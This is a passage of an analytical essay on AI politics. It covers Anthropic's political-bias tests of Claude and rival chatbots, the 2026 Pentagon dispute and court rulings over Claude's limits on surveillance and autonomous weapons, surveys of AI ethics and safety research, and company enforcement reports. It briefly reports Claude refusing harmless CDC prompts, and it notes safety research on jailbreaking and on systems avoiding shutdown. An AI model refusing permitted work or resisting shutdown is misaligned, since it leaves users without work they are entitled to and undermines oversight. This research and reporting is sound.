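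A model could also do well by being equally unhelpful to both sides, so Anthropic counted refusals separately. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Claude Opus, 3% for Claude Sonnet and almost none for Grok. Anthropic's third measure was how often answers acknowledged the opposing view, and it treated a high figure as a good sign. Claude Opus had the highest, at 46%. But the grader's scale runs from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for so much hedging that the reader can hardly find a position, and an answer counts only if it probably deserves a 4 or 5. A user who had asked for a persuasive essay might well consider that much hedging a fault.

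The most obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude's answers. To check the results, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders doing a similar task. The 92% is less impressive than it looks because most pairs passed, so two careless graders who nearly always answered "similarly helpful" would also agree most of the time.

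A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reported a kappa of 0.55 for the two graders. Given their observed agreement of 92%, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 82%. The observed figure is a little more than halfway from 82% to 100%, which is moderate agreement.

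The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was merely that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it. Claude's judgement seems better here, since Zvi Mowshowitz had complained about this kind of answer from Gemini. But the disagreement means Llama's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

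The system prompts are a bigger problem for the comparison. Anthropic tested Claude with hidden instructions that it had recently updated to ask for political balance, but tested GPT-5 without any. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can noticeably change the results. They can't explain all the differences in scores, since Gemini came first without them, but they may explain part of Claude's lead over GPT-5.

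Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, which is the best answer to suspicions about a company that grades itself. OpenAI had also graded itself, reporting in October that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of the company's earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

### What models answer when they have to choose

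One developer compared an even-handed model to a debate coach who trains both teams equally well but votes for the left. In July 2025 the developer had asked several models 2,500 political questions to see which positions they took. On a scale where 0.5 was the centre and higher numbers were further left, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.646, Grok 4 0.655 and GPT-4.1 0.745.

These figures partly support both Amodei and his critics. Claude was the closest to the centre, as Amodei would have hoped, but it was still left of centre. So was the chatbot Musk had built as an alternative to "woke" AI. However, this was one person's test, and a different set of questions could change every score.

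Results can also vary within one company. A LessWrong commenter noted that in one ranking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all models on both economic and social issues, while its older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. A good objection to such quizzes, raised in the same discussion, is that forcing a model to agree or disagree with short statements may reveal a leaning that it would correct for in a real conversation.

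It's also unclear what a perfect score would mean. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate opinions are political positions too. Anthropic could show that Claude treated two essay requests alike, but it couldn't use a single number to prove that Claude wasn't "woke".

### Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons

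American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the conflict from mostly undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

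These were only terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once the military was using it. Claude Gov had a program that scored prompts for risk but could not block them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

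Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

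Trump posted his "WOKE COMPANY" message the next afternoon. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

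Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the protections in that deal "safety theater", a phrase that a 2022 LessWrong post had used about OpenAI's content filters.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had acted under two different laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the orders on 26 March but left the department free to choose another supplier (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

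The department's earlier behaviour was strong evidence for this. It had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

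The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law on 25 September. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

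Henderson's objection seems strong, because a saboteur wouldn't normally disclose his plans in a contract. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That worry is reasonable for any AI model, but in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' "black box" models.

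On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

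Until then, the department can exclude Claude from its supply chain under one law, while Lin's ruling against the broader bans stands. Other parts of the government had already returned to Anthropic. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What "woke" meant in this dispute

The older complaint about "woke" AI concerned chatbots that refused harmless requests or slanted their answers. The closest case in Lin's account came in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin did not identify the prompts, but a disease agency could easily trigger filters against biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

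Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" had created a way to end contracts over politically slanted models, but he and Hegseth didn't use it against Anthropic. Hegseth's department relied on laws about threats to its supply chain. Michael's memo, as Lin quoted it, was about control of the model, contract terms and bad publicity, apart from a passing reference to "hidden biases".

In Trump's post, "woke" seems to have meant little more than disobedient and politically opposed to him. In the sentence containing the word, he accuses the company of trying to "dictate" how the military fights. Amodei gave a similar explanation in his leaked memo, writing that the department disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping its limits. He was not neutral, but the posts fit his account better than a complaint about Claude's answers.

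Hegseth's attack on effective altruism is more awkward for safety advocates because their field has ties to the movement. He put effective altruism next to "virtue-signaling", a common insult for progressive companies. This let him use culture-war language against the catastrophic-risk side of the old dispute between AI safety and AI ethics without mentioning bias or diversity.

The two limits were also hard to classify as being about either catastrophe or speech. Whether Claude can safely control a weapon is an engineering question. Surveillance is partly a question of privacy, so Anthropic, a company founded on the fear of catastrophe, was now fighting the government partly over AI ethics. But Amodei had also written about surveillance in January as a path to "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

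The government had a serious argument that didn't depend on Anthropic or Claude being woke. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. But the department could have avoided the veto by buying from another company, without trying to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

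Anthropic's supporters in court were politically mixed. FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) brought together free speech lawyers, a digital rights group and the libertarian Cato Institute. In the Washington case, retired senior military officers and Catholic theologians also filed briefs for the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. People who had spent years objecting to censorship by AI companies had good reason to join them, because Lin had found that the government was punishing an AI company for what it said.

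## What ethics researchers and trust-and-safety teams work on

People who described AI ethics and trust and safety as political content policing usually pointed to a few outspoken critics and some embarrassing products. Ethics researchers' papers and companies' reports on the accounts they ban and the material they remove are better evidence of what the two fields do. The papers are mostly about bias, which is a political subject, but very few are about what people or chatbots may say. The company reports are much harder to interpret.

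### What 3,550 papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, collected up to July 2025. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences. The safety papers were 383 from an earlier survey and 1,397 from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which excludes the LessWrong essays where much of this dispute took place.

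They listed 60 risks that ethics researchers study and 56 that safety researchers study. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and gave each paper up to three labels. The table shows some of the results.

| Field | Risk | Times assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Ethics | Lack of suitable ways to measure fairness | 319 |
| Ethics | Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 |
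| Ethics | Bias and censorship in automated moderation | 35 |
| Ethics | Hate speech or harassment using language models | 1 |
| Safety | Poor modelling choices | 282 |
| Safety | Wrongly specified goals and rewards | 145 |
| Safety | Jailbreaking | 82 |
| Safety | Design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 21 |

About half of the roughly 4,140 ethics labels belong to a broad group covering discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, so critics are right that the field shares many of its concerns with social-justice politics. But most of this work is about decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, and a fair lending rule does not restrict speech.

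Only 44 labels, about 1%, directly concern moderation, hate speech, political misinformation or incitement. In 35 of those 44, the risk was that moderation itself would be biased or excessive, a worry also raised in the "safety theater" post. A more generous count that includes papers on polarisation, damage to public debate and the erosion of shared knowledge comes to 275, or just under 7%. Adding the 113 labels for "biased data generation", the category closest to the complaint about Gemini's pictures, brings it to about 9%.

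The most common remedy was working out where bias comes from, with 453 labels. Involving affected people in a system's design had 290 and audits had 153, while detecting hate speech had 15.

Most research on making chatbots follow their makers' rules appears in the safety papers. These papers received 82 labels for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and 78 for training on human or AI feedback, which companies use to teach models to refuse requests. The ethics category nearest to jailbreaking, which also covers cyberattacks, received 7. More of the researchers who made content rules enforceable worked in AI safety than in AI ethics.

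The safety papers also focus less on the end of the world than the movement's essays do. Instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown because this helps a system achieve its other goals, received 120 labels, while self-improving AI received 37. Many of the other papers are about ordinary engineering faults, such as models failing on unfamiliar data. This partly reflects the choice of laboratories, which included Google Research and Meta, but it also fits David Krueger's view that the safety community stretched the word "safety" to cover everyday engineering.

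Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that nobody can explain. The two groups often have different goals for the same work. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, an ethics researcher typically wants an explanation that the applicant can use to challenge the decision. A safety researcher is more likely to want to understand how the program works internally in order to prevent errors. Safety researchers almost never involve affected people in design, and the ethics papers contain no work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

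The language of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The fields may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it may also be because more researchers are using AI to write and everyone's prose is starting to sound alike.

One person assigned all the labels from abstracts alone, so small differences between categories mean little, but the gap between 843 and 35 is too large for labeling errors to explain. A more serious limitation is that conference papers show very little about what ethics staff do inside companies. Academic researchers can study lending and hiring while a company's ethics team insists on a foolish rule for pictures.

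### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship links stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by its total matches, so a pure safety paper scored 1 and a pure ethics paper scored 0. Only 9.5% of papers fell in between.

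Among safety researchers, 73.5% of co-authorship links stayed within the field, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% did. Both figures are lower than the overall 83% because a link between the fields counts once in the total but once against each field. The separation is real, since about half the links would have stayed within one field if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

Roytburg and Miller also called the connection between the fields fragile, but their evidence for this is weaker. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 58% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. A more telling result is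 that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Hostility may not have caused any of this. Someone who studies credit scores and someone who studies how robots explore a room would rarely write a paper together even if they were on good terms. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised versions of itself, not with other pairs of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to know whether 83% is unusually high.

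### What companies report about enforcement

Trust and safety fits the critics' description better than academic ethics does, because some of its staff decide what people may post. Published figures give only a rough idea of how much of their work concerns disputed opinions and how much concerns crimes like fraud.

The largest source is the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send it a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. In August 2026 it held 3.7 billion decisions that 365 platforms had submitted over 180 days. The three most common categories were "other" violations of a platform's terms, unsafe or prohibited products, and failures to give consumers proper information. The last two have nothing to do with opinions, and they suggest that much of the total comes from online shops. But the "other"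 category, the largest, is a catch-all that could contain any amount of disputed speech.

Social media companies sent far fewer decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the 630 million decisions that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and found problems with the format, timing, consistency and completeness of the data at all eight. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, then fell about a month behind. Earlier researchers had found that platforms preferred vague categories and rarely named the rule a user had broken.

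The EU had tried to fix this by imposing a common format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that people could now easily compare how platforms dealt with scams or protected minors. Trujillo and colleagues' findings suggest that this was too optimistic.

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It had reported 690,000 for the same months of 2025. The two totals may not count the same things, because the later report lists the use of Claude from unsupported countries among the possible grounds for a ban, while the earlier one mentions only the company's usage policy. Neither report gives the reasons for the bans, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the banned users were spammers, hackers or people in unsupported countries.

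Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic's bans were wrong. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals (about 11%), up from 1,700 after 52,000 appeals (about 3%) in the previous six months. Either it was making more mistakes or it had become more willing to admit them.

Child abuse is the subject with the clearest numbers. American companies report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Hash matching requires no judgement about anyone's opinions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the same six months. OpenAI explained in an earlier report that it may report the same person or image more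 than once, so this total is not a count of offenders.

The best available figures on hacking are second-hand, from AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned during one year. People had used AI through 560 of them to help write malicious software, and through 54 to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Anthropic banned millions of other accounts that year, and the 832 may not include every hacker it caught.

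OpenAI's reports describe individual cases of fraud but give no totals. *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned networks that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation, and that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One network in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia and used a chatbot for some of the flirting. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), such groups mostly used AI to speed up things they were already doing.

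Some bans do involve politics. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Criticising the United States is legal, and OpenAI presented the case as deception by fake people. A rule against such deception is reasonable, but a suspicious reader can't tell from a handful of chosen cases whether the company looks equally hard for fake people who praise the United States.

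Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reported just over 100 complaints under the EU law in the second half of 2025. It classed 17% of them as defamation, 12% as fraud, 5% as misinformation and 3% as breaches of German hate-speech law. Misinformation and hate speech together make up about 8%, or about a quarter if defamation also counts as disputed speech. Outsiders filed these complaints, so the percentages don't measure what Automattic's staff wanted to remove. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), the company said that it routinely resists demands that undermine free expression, and that some people use European privacy and platform laws to make such demands.

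Marc Andreessen had predicted that governments would keep asking for more removals. OpenAI said in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it had received no orders from EU governments that year under the rules on illegal content and user information. This is slight evidence against his prediction, but a private phone call from an official would not appear in such a report.

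### Identity politics as an explanation

Ethics researchers might dismiss the risk of human extinction for political reasons even if they rarely study speech. Häggström suggests this in what he calls the most speculative part of his essay. He thinks many of them, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, see society mainly as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. A danger that would kill everyone equally is hard to fit into that view, so they may accept even weak evidence that the danger is not real.

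He looked for a psychological explanation because, in his experience, ethics researchers who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and do so badly when they try. His typical example is his panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum. As her opponent, he is not the best judge of her arguments, and people make bad arguments for many reasons besides politics. He also cites a report that a few AI professionals think it would at least be fair if AI killed everyone, but that report was about AI professionals in general, not ethics researchers in particular.

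The explanation also does not easily account for people on the right who dismiss the risk of extinction. Andreessen called the risk a "category error" and later endorsed Donald Trump. If he could reject the idea without any attachment to identity politics, an ethics researcher could too.

Häggström offers two other explanations that have little to do with left and right. Speakers who begin every talk with a joke about the *Terminator* films may eventually persuade themselves that the subject is silly. Safety researchers, himself included, have also often appealed to the interests of people who might live millions of years from now, which makes the danger sound remote. He now prefers to say that AI could kill us and the people we love within a few years. This last explanation is the most useful of the three because it puts some of the blame on his own side and has an obvious remedy.

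Häggström has firmer evidence about how some critics behaved. He found that demands for the other side to step back came mostly from the ethics camp. He also cites Meredith Whittaker, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, who called extinction risk a "ghost story" in 2023. Gebru and Torres later quoted Geoffrey Hinton's remark that superhuman AI was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but cut the last 14 words, in which he said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The cut made Hinton look indifferent to those problems, and Häggström is right to object.

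But the conduct of two or three famous people is poor evidence about a field with thousands of authors. One of his other examples, a call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", came from an editorial in *Nature*, and the journal's editors don't speak for ethics researchers. He also didn't count such demands systematically.

### Caricatures and real differences

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are largely caricatures, in which ethics researchers think AI is overhyped and all its problems are social, while safety researchers care only about extinction and think all its problems are technical. They point out that many people fit neither description, and that the left and the right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

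Bristow and colleagues also record complaints from each camp. Ethics researchers reported that safety people had called their concerns politically one-sided "pet issues". This would be direct evidence that people in AI safety portrayed ethics work as political, but Bristow and colleagues withheld the source to protect individuals, so readers can't check who said it or how many others agreed. Safety researchers complained about insults such as "fearmongering" and about critics who offered no argument.

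A safety researcher can also object to AI ethics work without mentioning politics. Roytburg and Miller describe an engineer's complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. This is a fair criticism of some papers, but it hardly applies to those that propose a precise measure of fairness. Measuring fairness is one of the field's main topics.

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the camps disagree, and suggest that one root of the disagreement is how likely each thinks it is that people will build AI they cannot control. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see money spent on that risk as wasted. The camps also tend to have different values. Safety researchers usually want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off. But both want stronger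 regulation and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously.

This is compatible with the co-authorship figures, since people can agree about regulation without writing papers together. In their September 2024 paper, Bristow and colleagues wrote that party politics had not yet entirely taken over the divide, but warned that it might. That reassurance became less convincing ten months later, when Trump signed his order against "woke AI".

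Some parts of the portrayal of AI ethics as political content policing can be tested. The count of papers is enough to reject the claim that academic AI ethics is mainly about policing speech. A survey could test Scott Aaronson's impression that ethics researchers are almost all on the left. It would need to include safety researchers too, because AE Studio found hardly any conservatives among them, so a similar result for ethics researchers would not distinguish the two fields.

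Counting papers cannot settle the other parts, which depend on judgement. Two people can agree on how often a hiring program rejects Black applicants and still disagree about whether correcting the program is politics or good engineering. Similarly, nobody can work out the chance of extinction from the number of researchers who worry about it.

The claim about trust and safety can be only partly checked, because companies keep much of the evidence private. Anthropic could show much of what its own trust-and-safety staff work on by publishing the reasons for its 11.4 million bans.
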